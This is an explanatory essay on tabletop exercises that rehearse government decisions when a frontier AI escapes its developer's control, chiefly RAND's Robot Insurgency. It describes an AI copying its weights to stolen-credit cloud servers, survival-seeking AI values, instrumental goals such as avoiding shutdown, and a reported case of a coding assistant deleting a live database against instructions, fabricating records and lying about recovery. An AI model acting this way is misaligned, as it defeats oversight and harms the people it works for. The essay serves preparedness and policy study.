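# Exercises Rehearsing Government Decisions When a Frontier AI System Escapes Its Developer's Control

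## What an AI loss-of-control exercise rehearses

A tabletop exercise is a rehearsal conducted entirely in conversation. Players take assigned roles, hear about a fictional crisis as it unfolds and decide how to respond. Most exercises run in rounds. In each round, the organisers brief the players, the players debate and settle on a course of action, and then the crisis develops further, usually for the worse. Afterwards the organisers write an after-action report on what the players said and decided. Emergency planners have long used the format to prepare for floods, epidemics and wars.

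In the past few years, a handful of research organisations have run exercises on losing control of artificial intelligence. The players act as a government that learns, often late and from confusing fragments of information, that an AI system is running where nobody can control it. The system is a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models of its time, and its developer, the company that trained it, can no longer simply turn it off.

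### How a model gets out of its developer's control

A trained model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of weights, the numbers that training has adjusted and that determine what the model produces in response to a given input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute (chips, data centres and supporting software) can run the model. Developers of frontier models mostly keep the weights on servers they own or rent, and sell access over the internet. As long as no copy exists elsewhere, shutting down those servers stops the model.

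Suppose a developer uses a model as an agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, and gives it wide access to the company's computers. Over a weekend the agent copies its weights to cloud servers rented with a stolen credit card. On Monday the staff notice and shut down every machine they have, but the copies keep running. To stop them, someone has to find the servers and persuade or compel the provider, which may be in another country, to disconnect them, all faster than the copies can spread. The agent could do this simply because copying itself was a useful step in its task, without resenting its owners or wanting freedom.

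Researchers have seen parts of this in the laboratory. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes a study in which a model copied code and weights to new servers when it had the opportunity. The researchers had presented the weights to the model as its own. Models at that point could not reliably complete other steps, such as passing cloud companies' identity checks for new customers, and Bengio and colleagues judged that such demonstrations were still far from a system that could survive determined attempts to shut it down. The report was published in February 2026, five months before AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

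### What counts as loss of control

Bengio and colleagues use the term loss of control for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The first condition excludes a model whose weights a foreign intelligence service has stolen and is running, because the service controls it even though the developer does not. It also excludes an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, because each user can switch off their own copy even though the developer cannot withdraw the model. The second condition excludes ordinary misbehaviour, such as a chatbot producing threats against a user, an example Bengio and colleagues give. Nobody intended the threats, but they alone do not put the chatbot beyond recovery.

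Ross Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition and separates its two cases. Where regaining control is extremely costly, a government needs a plan for containing the system, removing the threat and recovering afterwards. Where regaining control is impossible, the only useful work is done beforehand, by making infrastructure harder for a machine to take over. Tabletop exercises almost necessarily rehearse the first case, because players need something to decide. Even so, in RAND's Robot Insurgency, the best-documented exercise, many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the AI agents had already spread so far.

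Gruetzemacher also separates adversarial from accidental loss of control. In the adversarial case, a system works against the people trying to stop it, and the response has to escalate as the system adapts. Accidental cases include many automated systems interacting too fast for people to intervene, or a society so dependent on AI that it cannot agree to switch it off. For these, Gruetzemacher recommends something closer to the automatic halts that stock exchanges use. The exercises mostly rehearse the adversarial case, in which the government faces a "rogue AI", the literature's term for a system acting on its own against the wishes of its developer and of any government.

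Definitions of loss of control differ, and the differences would matter in a real incident. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND Europe study that the British government commissioned, defines it as human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. This definition does not require that recovery be costly or impossible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions across research papers, laws and other industries and found no consensus on how capable the system must be, or on whether people can regain control. They propose three degrees instead. Deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to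 contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. The exercises portray roughly the middle degree. Stix and colleagues argue that a government working from too loose a definition will raise false alarms over minor faults. Somani and colleagues also found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

### How it differs from misuse

Misuse, or malicious use, means that a person directs an AI system to cause harm. Criminals who have a model write ransomware are misusing it, and so is a state that uses one to attack a power grid, however capable the model is. A government facing misuse has somebody to arrest, sanction, deter or bargain with. The players in the second half of Robot Insurgency had no such person or state to deal with. The agents did not communicate and had no known motives, so players asked for an analysis of the AI's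 "psychology" to judge what it was trying to do.

Misuse and loss of control can overlap. Bengio and colleagues point out that someone might deliberately build or instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that AI should be free of it. This would begin as misuse and become loss of control once the person could no longer control the system. In the first hours, the two could look identical from the outside, so exercises that stage misuse remain useful for comparison.

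### Why officials rehearse it

The main argument for rehearsing comes from RAND, a US research organisation that works largely on security policy. In *Infinite Potential*, the after-action report on Robot Insurgency, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could match people across intellectual tasks. Because its effects could be very large and are hard to foresee in detail, they doubt the US government will deal with AGI mainly by making policy in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises and specific incidents that demand a response. If they are right, officials can still prepare by working out ahead of time what they would need to know, what tools they would want and which plans should already be written.

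RAND's forecast is about how governments behave, and the exercises do not test it. The legislative evidence is mixed. California has passed a law that lists loss of control among the safety incidents that AI developers must identify and report, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has developers assess and mitigate the risk, as Stix and colleagues note. Lawmakers have therefore acted before a catastrophe, but these rules fall on companies. The Future Society's *AI Security Policy* distinguishes reporting an incident from responding to one, and notes that no US federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. RAND's forecast therefore seems strongest on the government's own conduct in the first days.

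Security officials have voiced a more cautious version of the concern. In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, Director General of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, used his annual threat update to raise the possibility of autonomous AI systems evading human oversight. According to a House of Lords Library briefing for a parliamentary debate in January 2026, he said he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios and was on the whole a tech optimist, but "it would be reckless to ignore the potential for it to cause harm". He did not point to a particular system or plot. He based his case on the duty of security agencies to think ahead, which does not depend on loss of control being likely.

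Experts disagree sharply about how likely loss of control is. Some of those whom Bengio and colleagues survey consider human extinction plausible. Others think AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. An official who sides with the sceptics can still find a two-hour rehearsal worthwhile if being wrong would do enough harm. A stronger objection is that rehearsing one scenario may prepare people for the wrong crisis. Peter Huang, who took part in a 2025 simulation, said that there was no plan or manual for any of the contingencies he had faced, and that writing one to cover them all seemed impossible. He valued the workshop as a place to start.

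Smith and colleagues also argue for a game over a conventional study because games suit problems in which nobody yet knows which factors matter or how they connect. The points where players get stuck or disagree reveal the structure of such a problem. The game produces a list of questions and missing tools, not an estimate of how likely the crisis is.

### The exercises

Robot Insurgency has the fullest published record. RAND ran it four times from spring 2025. Players act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level committee of the US National Security Council that advises the President, and face a vast cyberattack that turns out to be the work of rogue AI agents. Huang's remark comes from a simulation that the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, held in Washington on 8 April 2025. According to the institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), players representing US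 agencies and foreign governments had to interpret ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI company. In the exercise run by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* forecast, one player acts as the AI. Steven Adler describes playing that part in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*; each half-hour round of his game represented a few months. In *Intelligence Rising*, from the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), players act as officials of major states and executives of technology companies competing to develop AI over the coming decades.

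The fifth set of exercises, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France, concerned misuse and serves here as a comparison. RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, had senior officials play cabinet members. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which criminals exploit FlowGPT, a fictional model with government backing, to mount large-scale cyberattacks. A rival open-weight model then appears with the same capabilities and few safeguards, and the government loses the leverage it had over a single company. Because people direct the attacks throughout, the exercises do not test how officials would respond to an AI system acting alone. However, a runaway model would also cause a loss of leverage.

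These games rehearse different kinds of loss of control. Robot Insurgency spans about a week of fictional time and opens with an unmistakable disaster. One speaker in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on a loss-of-control "warning shot" argued that the most dangerous case is one where control slips away so gradually that nobody notices, and preferred systematic monitoring to a rushed intervention mid-crisis. Players can learn little about that case from a game that begins with an alarm. The AI Futures and Cambridge games, which cover months or decades, come closer to a gradual loss but give less detail about what a government would do on any given day.

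### The decisions, in order

Gruetzemacher divides incident management into detection, verification, containment, neutralisation of the threat, and recovery. Neutralisation has to come before anyone relaxes the containment measures, because a contained system might have left dormant copies elsewhere. The list describes the technical work well but covers less of the political work that has to happen before containment is possible. The exercises include much of that political work.

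A government must first work out what has happened, especially whether a foreign state, criminals or the AI itself caused it. Robot Insurgency's players wanted to confront China in one case and cooperate with it in another. Next, the government must decide who leads. RAND's design settles this by seating the Principals Committee from the start, whereas the Institute for Security and Technology's players had to coordinate across agencies with diverging priorities. Whoever leads then needs legal power over a private company and its computers, as well as the developer's information and help, because much of the expertise is in the private sector. The European officials relied on the developer's own, possibly biased, account of its model's risks.

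The government only then turns to shutting down, isolating or seizing systems at home, the step most people picture first. It deals with copies running in other countries last, because no government can lawfully switch them off by its own order. Robot Insurgency's players wanted a back channel to Beijing in place before any such crisis. A real emergency would not follow this sequence. In the first turn, RAND's players were already debating which machines to shut down, before they knew whom or what they were fighting.

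## How the exercises are run and what their results can show

Robot Insurgency takes two hours and requires no preparation from its players. Smith and colleagues kept it short so that it would be easy to repeat with new groups. They wanted to hear from people with very different careers because nobody knows what form a crisis with advanced AI would take. The format derives from RAND's older "Day After" exercises and suits 10 to 16 players. Each player takes a seat on the Principals Committee, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who has called the meeting. Players speak for the interests and responsibilities of their offices but don't have to imitate anyone who has held them.

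### The scenario

The scenario begins in late 2025 or early 2026, less than a year after the exercises were run. The organisers tell players to assume that technology, known security weaknesses and world politics are much as they are in reality.

In turn 1, an expert briefs the committee on a cyberattack against cyber-physical systems, which are machines and installations run by software. The targets include driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruptions across the United States, and a fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world. The government does not know who is responsible. Players question the expert, and the facilitator then leads a discussion of who might be behind the attack, how to respond and how to prevent another. The committee also receives courses of action that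 RAND wrote but the exercise presents as the work of the committee's staff. It must make a recommendation to the President.

Turn 2 is set a week later. Investigators have confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have since spread through cyber-physical systems worldwide and begun taking control of factories, and their goals are unknown. Players review their turn 1 recommendations and decide what to do now. In some runs the facilitator also asks them to "backcast", which means working backwards from the crisis to find what someone could have done earlier to prevent or soften it.

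Nobody plays the agents in Robot Insurgency, and RAND writes both turns in advance, so the agents spread no matter what the committee recommended the week before. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews the main kinds of wargame and calls the simplest a "decision game", in which players get a prompt, answer questions about it and explain their reasoning, but their choices don't affect what happens next. In more elaborate games, an adjudicator rules on what each action achieves. RAND calls Robot Insurgency a tabletop exercise, but it is close to a decision game in this respect, because a committee that isolates data centres in turn 1 never finds out whether that would have worked.

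### From notes to findings

A dedicated notetaker at every run records three kinds of material. Key issues are the judgements on which the players' recommendations depended, such as whether China was involved. Capabilities are things players wished the government could already do. Playbooks are plans, written in advance, that set out who does what in a given kind of crisis. The notetaker records what players ask for outright and what their discussion implies they need. RAND analysts who watched the sessions then review the notes from all the runs and compile the lists. For Robot Insurgency, they listed seven key issues, seven capabilities and five playbooks.

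The public's reaction illustrates how an item gets onto these lists. Players chose to discuss it in two of the four runs. In turn 1 they wanted to prevent a panic, and in turn 2 they considered how people might try to defend themselves against the machines. Some players favoured civil defence in which civilians might even destroy dangerous devices. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment the government needed and make the crisis worse. The two sides did not settle the argument, but both wanted a plan for talking to the public, and a messaging plan became the first playbook on the list. The analysts themselves inferred that the government needs a way to track the public's mood and sense of threat. A reader of the after-action report therefore has to separate what players wanted from what analysts concluded they would need. Smith and colleagues usually mark the difference by writing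 that players "stated" one thing and that a discussion "implied" another.

Smith and colleagues give few numbers. They report whether an issue came up in all four runs, in two or in one, but not how many players raised it, and they mostly do not identify the runs. "Many participants" could mean six people or thirty. The committee did not vote, and the report does not include each group's final recommendation to the President.

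### Who played

The four runs took place within two months. The totals below are sums of the player numbers that Smith and colleagues published for each run.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
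| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Seventeen of the 50 players were current or former officials, and eleven of them were in run 4, the only run without analysts. Run 3 had one government staff member and eleven analysts, nine of them junior. So when Smith and colleagues write that "participants in all exercises" wanted something, they are describing both a group of officials and a group made up mostly of junior analysts playing cabinet secretaries. They mention two groups with senior principals who played roles they knew first-hand, but their table lists principals in three runs, so one run's principal may have played an unfamiliar role.

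The officials were fairly senior. The former officials included deputy secretaries and other political appointees from several administrations, as well as civil servants who had worked on national security and technology policy. Most had at least five years of experience in senior decision-making or carrying out policy. Among the current officials, civil servants outnumbered political appointees and military officers.

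How RAND recruited participants affects what the results can show. The team began with people whose current or most recent office dealt heavily with AI policy. It then added people from agencies whose national security duties AGI might affect, people whom earlier invitees recommended, policymakers who had shown an interest in AI, and people suggested by RAND's own AI experts. This is a sensible way to find informed participants, but it favours those who already think the subject deserves two hours of their time. Officials who regard a rogue AI as science fiction had fewer ways to be invited.

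Smith and colleagues say they invited players from the Departments of War, State, Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence community. They do not mention the Department of Homeland Security, which has the main civilian responsibility for protecting critical infrastructure, or the Department of Justice, which would have to defend any emergency order in court. Players did not know which infrastructure to protect first, and fell back on Homeland Security's published list of critical sectors. People from that department might have known more, so some of the ignorance the exercises recorded may have been the players' rather than the government's.

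### A small part of a large series

Rich Girven of RAND reported in October 2025 that the team had completed 52 runs across nine scenarios, including Robot Insurgency, with more than 1,400 player-hours in total. That is about 13 players per two-hour session. The four Robot Insurgency runs account for roughly 100 of the player-hours.

Other scenarios have had more runs. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six runs of a game in which China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year while an American company says it has already done so. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers a game about AI-designed viruses that had ten runs and 119 players. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total number of simulations in the hundreds. These have given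 the team plenty of practice at running the format, but they add little evidence about loss of control because most scenarios concern something else.

### Other ways to stage a loss of control

The Institute for Security and Technology ran a game alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium on emerging technologies. Players first went through the institute's research on AI risks. The game started with a suspected incident inside a company. Signs of foreign interference appeared next, then weaknesses in infrastructure, and then the possibility that China had achieved AGI. The roles included the Central Intelligence Agency, the State Department and China.

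Having someone play China is an advantage over RAND's design. Robot Insurgency's committee could decide to seek Beijing's help, but no player could refuse on Beijing's behalf. The institute's short account lists questions the teams struggled with, such as how to check the intelligence and what response would be proportionate, but doesn't record what they decided. The institute concluded that current models of crisis response may not suit the speed and ambiguity of AI threats. That may well be right, but one session with players who had just studied the institute's own research is weak evidence for it.

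The AI Futures Project's game does have someone to play the AI. In the run that Adler describes, he took that role. About a dozen people sat round a table, among them a President, a chief of staff and one man representing everybody who works on AI safety. The story followed the pace of the *AI 2027* forecast, in which AI systems improve their successors and become superhuman by the end of 2027. Adler began by rolling dice to determine the AI's values. The result was an AI that was not evil but would choose its own survival whenever that conflicted with doing right by humanity.

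The designers use dice to set the AI's values because many researchers think nobody can yet reliably give an AI system the values its developer intends. Players therefore cannot assume in advance that the AI is friendly or hostile. A person playing the AI can also adapt, lie and exploit mistakes, which RAND's silent agents cannot do. But Adler acknowledges that his plans as the AI were probably worse than anything a real superintelligence would devise.

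A human who underplays the AI would make the game too easy, but players can also err the other way by granting the AI whatever powers they imagine it has. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a participant's account of a Washington exercise based on *AI 2027*, describes a game in which well-known AI thinkers and people from government shut the AI down worldwide and still lost, because a copy was in hiding. According to the account, the defeat came from a discussion at the end, in which players largely agreed that such an AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else. The discussion is an interesting record of what informed people believe, but it does not test whether they are right.

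*Intelligence Rising* has a much longer record. Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams compete, two as states and two as technology companies. Each turn, every team commits to its moves without knowing the others', and the facilitator then resolves them all at once. Teams can keep some moves secret. Each team can take only two policy actions a turn, so it has to set priorities. It also divides its research effort among branches of a "technology tree", a chart of which AI advances depend on which. The designers track each team's budget and its military, cyber and "soft" power, and use these to judge whether an action succeeds.

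This gives players consequences, which Robot Insurgency does not, but those consequences come largely from the facilitator. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that facilitators differed in how they resolved moves such as nationalising a company, and in how they decided whether an advanced AI system turned out to be safe. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, discussed it with one another and then wrote the paper, and they acknowledge that they pushed stories in particular directions. Their findings come from their recollections, which they listed separately and then grouped into themes together. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games.

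Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be well informed and worried about AI risk. The other 38 were for existing groups, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues sort into university courses, think tanks and charities, student groups, training courses, AI companies, academics, insurers and a few others. The list has no category for government officials, though some may have played. The games are therefore better evidence of how people interested in AI expect a race to unfold than of how a cabinet would handle an emergency.

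Each of these games has a rule or procedure that determines whether humans lose control. RAND's script makes it certain. Dice set the AI's values in Adler's game, and a facilitator judges the outcome in *Intelligence Rising*. The Institute for Security and Technology's players had to act while still unsure. These are reasonable ways of starting a discussion, but a count of how many games ended in disaster would reflect those rules and procedures rather than the odds of a real escape.

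### Rehearsals with officials and legislators

Officials have rehearsed AI crises more often than they have rehearsed the escape of an AI system. The European exercises that Shamir and colleagues report are the closest in form to RAND's because they use the same two-turn "Day After" method. Each session had 15 to 20 senior officials, about as many officials as all four runs of Robot Insurgency combined. The European exercises are therefore the better sample of how senior officials behave in a simulated cabinet, although they rehearsed a crisis of criminal misuse rather than an escape.

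Canada's government has discussed escape directly. On 26 March 2025 the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes how about 30 participants, including security and intelligence officials, researchers and people from the AI industry, spent a day discussing five scenarios for the world in 2030. In the mildest, AI progress stalls. In the most extreme, "Rogue ASI", one or more artificial superintelligences (systems far more capable than people) are beyond anyone's control. The workshop report's response to that scenario is international cooperation to stop anyone from building such a system.

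That policy is for the years before a loss of control. The Ottawa participants compared possible futures and did not manage an unfolding crisis, so the workshop shows little about what a government would do in the first week of one. It does show that a national government thought the possibility of losing control was worth a day of its security officials' time.

In the United States, the sessions with serving officials and legislators have stayed nearer to familiar threats:

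- In June 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal body that helps defend civilian networks, brought more than 50 AI experts from government and industry to a Microsoft office in Virginia for four hours. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) lists OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Palantir among the companies. They practised sharing information about an attack. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* records two such exercises, both on cooperation during AI security incidents.
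- In January 2025 federal officials and public safety leaders met at an emergency operations centre in Fairfax County, Virginia, to consider how AI could disrupt the emergency services, from slower responses to a prolonged shutdown, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* (2025).
- In July 2026 members and staff of two House committees, Homeland Security and the select committee on China, played a Taiwan crisis at the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) describes AI-backed Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure, so the legislators had a state to deter.

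These sessions probably still have practical value for a loss of control. The CISA exercises in particular put government staff in the same room as the companies whose help they would need. It is unknown whether they covered anything like a runaway model, because CISA did not disclose the simulated incident, which Axios calls standard practice.

Secrecy limits the record in other ways. The Ottawa workshop ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it, so readers cannot tell a spy's view from a software executive's. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) cites an Axios report from October 2026 that AI companies are running internal exercises for "the day after" a major AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. These may be the most realistic rehearsals, since the companies know their own systems, but they take place in private. In public games,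 officials cannot mention classified capabilities because the session will end in a published report, so a statement that the government lacks a particular tool deserves some caution.

### How much weight the results can bear

RAND's stated aim is modest, which Girven describes as "not prediction but preparedness". Much criticism of wargames does not apply to a project with that aim, because an exercise can uncover questions without a representative sample.

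League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, mainly criticize games presented as producing scientific results. They argue that wargames normally have few runs and uncontrolled variables, which would be unacceptable in other sciences, and they blame tight resources more than carelessness. They add that players' backgrounds create biases that are hard to measure, and that games create a pressure to act that real life does not.

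League and Dawson's own experiment illustrates how sensitive a game can be to the instructions its players receive. They had AI models play two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. The states avoided war, even after the designers gave one side more nuclear weapons. When the designers instead gave that side an explicit goal, to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson stress that they ran each version only a few times, too few to establish why the outcomes differed. Human players may well behave differently, but the warning about instructions also applies to exercises with people.

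Some results of Robot Insurgency may reflect its script. RAND's synopsis of turn 1 already has the government entertaining military options against suspected states and considering a shutdown of digital systems "to contain AI agents". The organisers also asked players directly whom they blamed. Players in every run debated who had caused the attack and wanted to shut machines down. If the staff papers offered those options, their popularity reveals little. Results that the script did not obviously call for are more informative. Players in only one of the four runs pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks the government needed to organise its response, but this may reveal more about how the players thought than a finding that came up in all four.

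A problem that stumped both the junior analysts in run 3 and the officials in run 4 is probably not due to inexperience. The comparison is rough, though, because RAND made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs to sharpen the discussion.

Girven goes beyond the modest aim when he calls the sessions "a growing empirical base" for understanding how people reason about AGI. The 52 runs might support some claims of that kind, such as which requests recur across crises. To support claims about how officials in particular think, the published results would have to separate officials from analysts, and the Robot Insurgency report does not do that. Smith and colleagues are more careful. They write that they will judge which policies are best only after a sufficiently large number of runs of a single scenario, which implies that four are too few.

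The funding may also make some readers wary. RAND paid for the work with its own income and gifts from donors, who include Open Philanthropy, Longview, Founders Pledge and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Several of them have long funded research on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings, and there is no sign that any of them shaped what players said. Funding is more likely to affect which crises are chosen for a game. Smith and colleagues say they chose to "lean into" loss of control because people often describe the potential harm as very large, although they thought it unclear how the risk might appear in practice.

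Lawson has a related worry about what happens after publication. He argues that in thirty years of debate over cybersecurity, journalists and politicians have treated frightening scenarios as evidence of the threat, reasoning that if serious people are rehearsing for it, it must be likely. He is criticising the AI companies and the coverage of them, but a report in which former deputy secretaries confront a machine uprising is easy to misuse in the same way. The best protection is to read the results as findings about the government's readiness. If players could not say who had the authority to disconnect a data centre, that gap exists whether or not an AI ever escapes.

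RAND's planned next round would produce stronger evidence. Some players may be given the ability to analyse and attribute the attack quickly, or a scenario in which critical infrastructure has already been strengthened. Others may be asked to critique a finished playbook. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a typology by Bartels that distinguishes games that explore the structure of a problem from games that change one condition to see how decisions change. The first four runs were exploratory, and the reruns would move towards the second type.

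Even then, RAND would have to decide how well the new capability works in the exercise, so the reruns could show whether players use it sensibly but not whether anyone can build it. With 11 to 14 people in a room, decisions could also change because different people attended. Running each version several times, with a similar share of officials each time, would help separate the effect of the capability from the effect of who took part.

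## Working out what has happened

Robot Insurgency's players debated who had launched the cyberattack in turn 1. According to Smith and colleagues, they favoured different responses for different culprits, and many of the responses that would work best against one culprit ruled out those that would work best against another. The players therefore had to establish who or what caused the attack, a task known as attribution, before taking any decisive step.

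### A response for each suspect

Players said that an attack by the Chinese government would be an act of war. They wanted an assertive response that would pre-empt Chinese action in other important places, such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States might need a broad international coalition, and players would want China in it. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States would have to cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading.

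In the table below, "favoured" marks a response players wanted for that suspect, and "no-regret" marks a step they thought worth taking whoever was responsible. The other entries are inferred from the players' view that the United States could hardly confront China and work closely with it at the same time.

| Action | If China did it | If terrorists did it | If a rogue AI did it |
|---|---|---|---|
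| Mobilise to pre-empt China around Taiwan | Favoured | Loses a coalition partner | Prevents cooperation on networks |
| Build a broad coalition that includes China | Conflicts with mobilising | Favoured | Compatible |
| Lock down networks together with China | Conflicts with mobilising | Compatible | Favoured |
| Harden critical infrastructure and military command and communications | No-regret | No-regret | No-regret |
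| Isolate data centres that may be compromised | No-regret | No-regret | No-regret |
| Plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and driverless cars | No-regret | No-regret | No-regret |

If the President sends forces towards Taiwan and investigators find a week later that AI agents acted alone, many of them running on Chinese servers, the United States will need Chinese officials to disconnect those servers while they prepare for war. Wrongly blaming AI agents for a Chinese military attack would also be dangerous. Close cooperation on networks would mean telling Beijing which American systems had failed and how, and this would help the Chinese military assess the damage it had done.

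The table also suggests that the committee could make progress without a full answer. It would have reason to work with China if either terrorists or a rogue AI were responsible, so the diplomatic choice depends mostly on whether the Chinese state was behind the attack. In their heading for the issue, Smith and colleagues give equal weight to who carried out the attack and whether China had any involvement. If investigators could rule out Beijing, the committee could start building a coalition before knowing whether the attacker was a terrorist group or a rogue AI.

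In Robot Insurgency, turn 2 opens with confirmation that AI agents were responsible, so players never had to face the consequences of a wrong guess. A real committee might wait much longer than a week for an answer, or get one that half its members doubted. In every run, multiple players wanted the government to invest in analysing and attributing AI-enabled attacks quickly.

### Acting before the answer arrives

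Players also discussed what to do in the meantime and came up with the three no-regret actions in the table. Hardening is the clearest example. Better defences make a water plant harder to break into whether the attacker is a Chinese military hacker, a terrorist or an AI agent, so the government loses nothing by starting before it knows which of them it faces.

Smith and colleagues also call these options "attribution agnostic", which is more accurate than "no-regret" because the actions make sense under every theory of the attack but can still do harm. Isolating a data centre cuts off every business and public service that depends on it. Deciding which data centres look suspect also takes some of the same investigation that players were waiting for. Hardening military communications is prudent, but Chinese analysts who noticed it could read it as preparation for a strike. Of the three, only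 drawing up plans to neutralise dangerous machines has few drawbacks. The actions give players more time for attribution but do not replace it.

### Whether more attacks were coming

Players in every run worried about a second attack. Smith and colleagues report that this uncertainty pushed players towards more aggressive responses and towards prevention, even when prevention would itself be disruptive.

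The possibility of another attack makes it harder to wait for better attribution. Waiting a few days for evidence does little harm if the attack was a single event, but could kill people if another is due tomorrow. The less players knew, the more they wanted information and the riskier it was to wait for it. Some of the drift towards harsher steps may come from the pressure to act that League and Dawson see in games, but a real cabinet with 26 people dead would also feel pressure.

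One option is to investigate the vulnerability instead of the attacker. Smith and colleagues infer a need to analyse quickly which vulnerability the attackers used and how many other American systems share it. Engineers can often study a flaw in a driverless car's control software without knowing who exploited it, and the committee could learn from their findings how large a second attack could be. In one run, players treated this analysis as part of a wider investment in cyberdefence.

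Players also feared that China or another state would exploit the chaos, and asked for options to deter that. They would need these options even if Beijing had nothing to do with the attack. The committee could then have to warn China off Taiwan while asking for its help with the agents. Judging by the players' own reasoning, doing both would be very hard.

### Whose AI it was, and whether anyone meant it

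Players wanted a reliable way to trace the agents' origin or owner, partly so they could rally other countries against a dangerous attacker. They also wanted to know whether the attack was an accident. These are separate questions, but people listing suspects tend to treat them as one.

If a Chinese company had trained the agents and they escaped during a test, the attack would have originated in China without any Chinese official ordering it. Treating it as an act of war would be a disastrous error, and the company would probably have the most useful information about the agents. The scenario also includes similar attacks around the world, so if the agents came from an American company, other governments would count Washington among their suspects.

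To work out what had happened, players wanted to capture copies of the model and study them. Some thought the government should develop the ability to do this itself, while others preferred to partner quickly with AI companies. Either way, investigators would depend on the owners and operators of the affected networks for evidence of what the agents had done.

Gruetzemacher uses "accidental" in a different sense, to describe the AI's behaviour rather than its owner's intentions. An adversarial loss of control calls for restrictions that last until the threat is gone, while an accidental one calls for a quick cut-off and restart. Responders who confused the two could restart the networks too soon and give a hostile system a second chance, or keep them down for weeks over a runaway feedback loop and do needless damage.

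The two can look alike. Gruetzemacher describes a case in which AI systems embedded across several kinds of infrastructure start to coordinate, and the result resembles a deliberate attack although none of them has a strategy. The agents in turn 2, which spread worldwide and take over factories without saying anything, could be either kind. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that telling them apart matters a great deal in practice, but places detection and verification outside the framework, so the players' question remains open.

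### What a silent AI wants

In turn 2, players wanted to understand the silent agents' motives, partly so that somebody could try to talk to them. They also suggested drawing up rules of engagement for this kind of opponent, because the United States had never faced an autonomous being that existed mainly in computer networks.

Officials may learn little about the agents' motives from their conduct. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), sets out a common argument that highly capable systems with very different final goals could pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources. If so, agents that seize factories could have almost any aim, including a harmless one pursued without limits.

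Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a simple computer game. The coin always lay at the far right of the level, and the agent learned to reach it. When the researchers moved the coin to the middle, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. Its behaviour in training had fitted the goals of collecting the coin and reaching the right-hand end equally well, and the researchers could tell which one it had learned only by changing the game. A committee watching unknown agents during a crisis would have far less evidence about their goals.

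The agents may lie when questioned. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recount a 2025 case in which an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The assistant then created more than 4,000 fictitious user records that hid the loss. When questioned, it falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data, which delayed the recovery.

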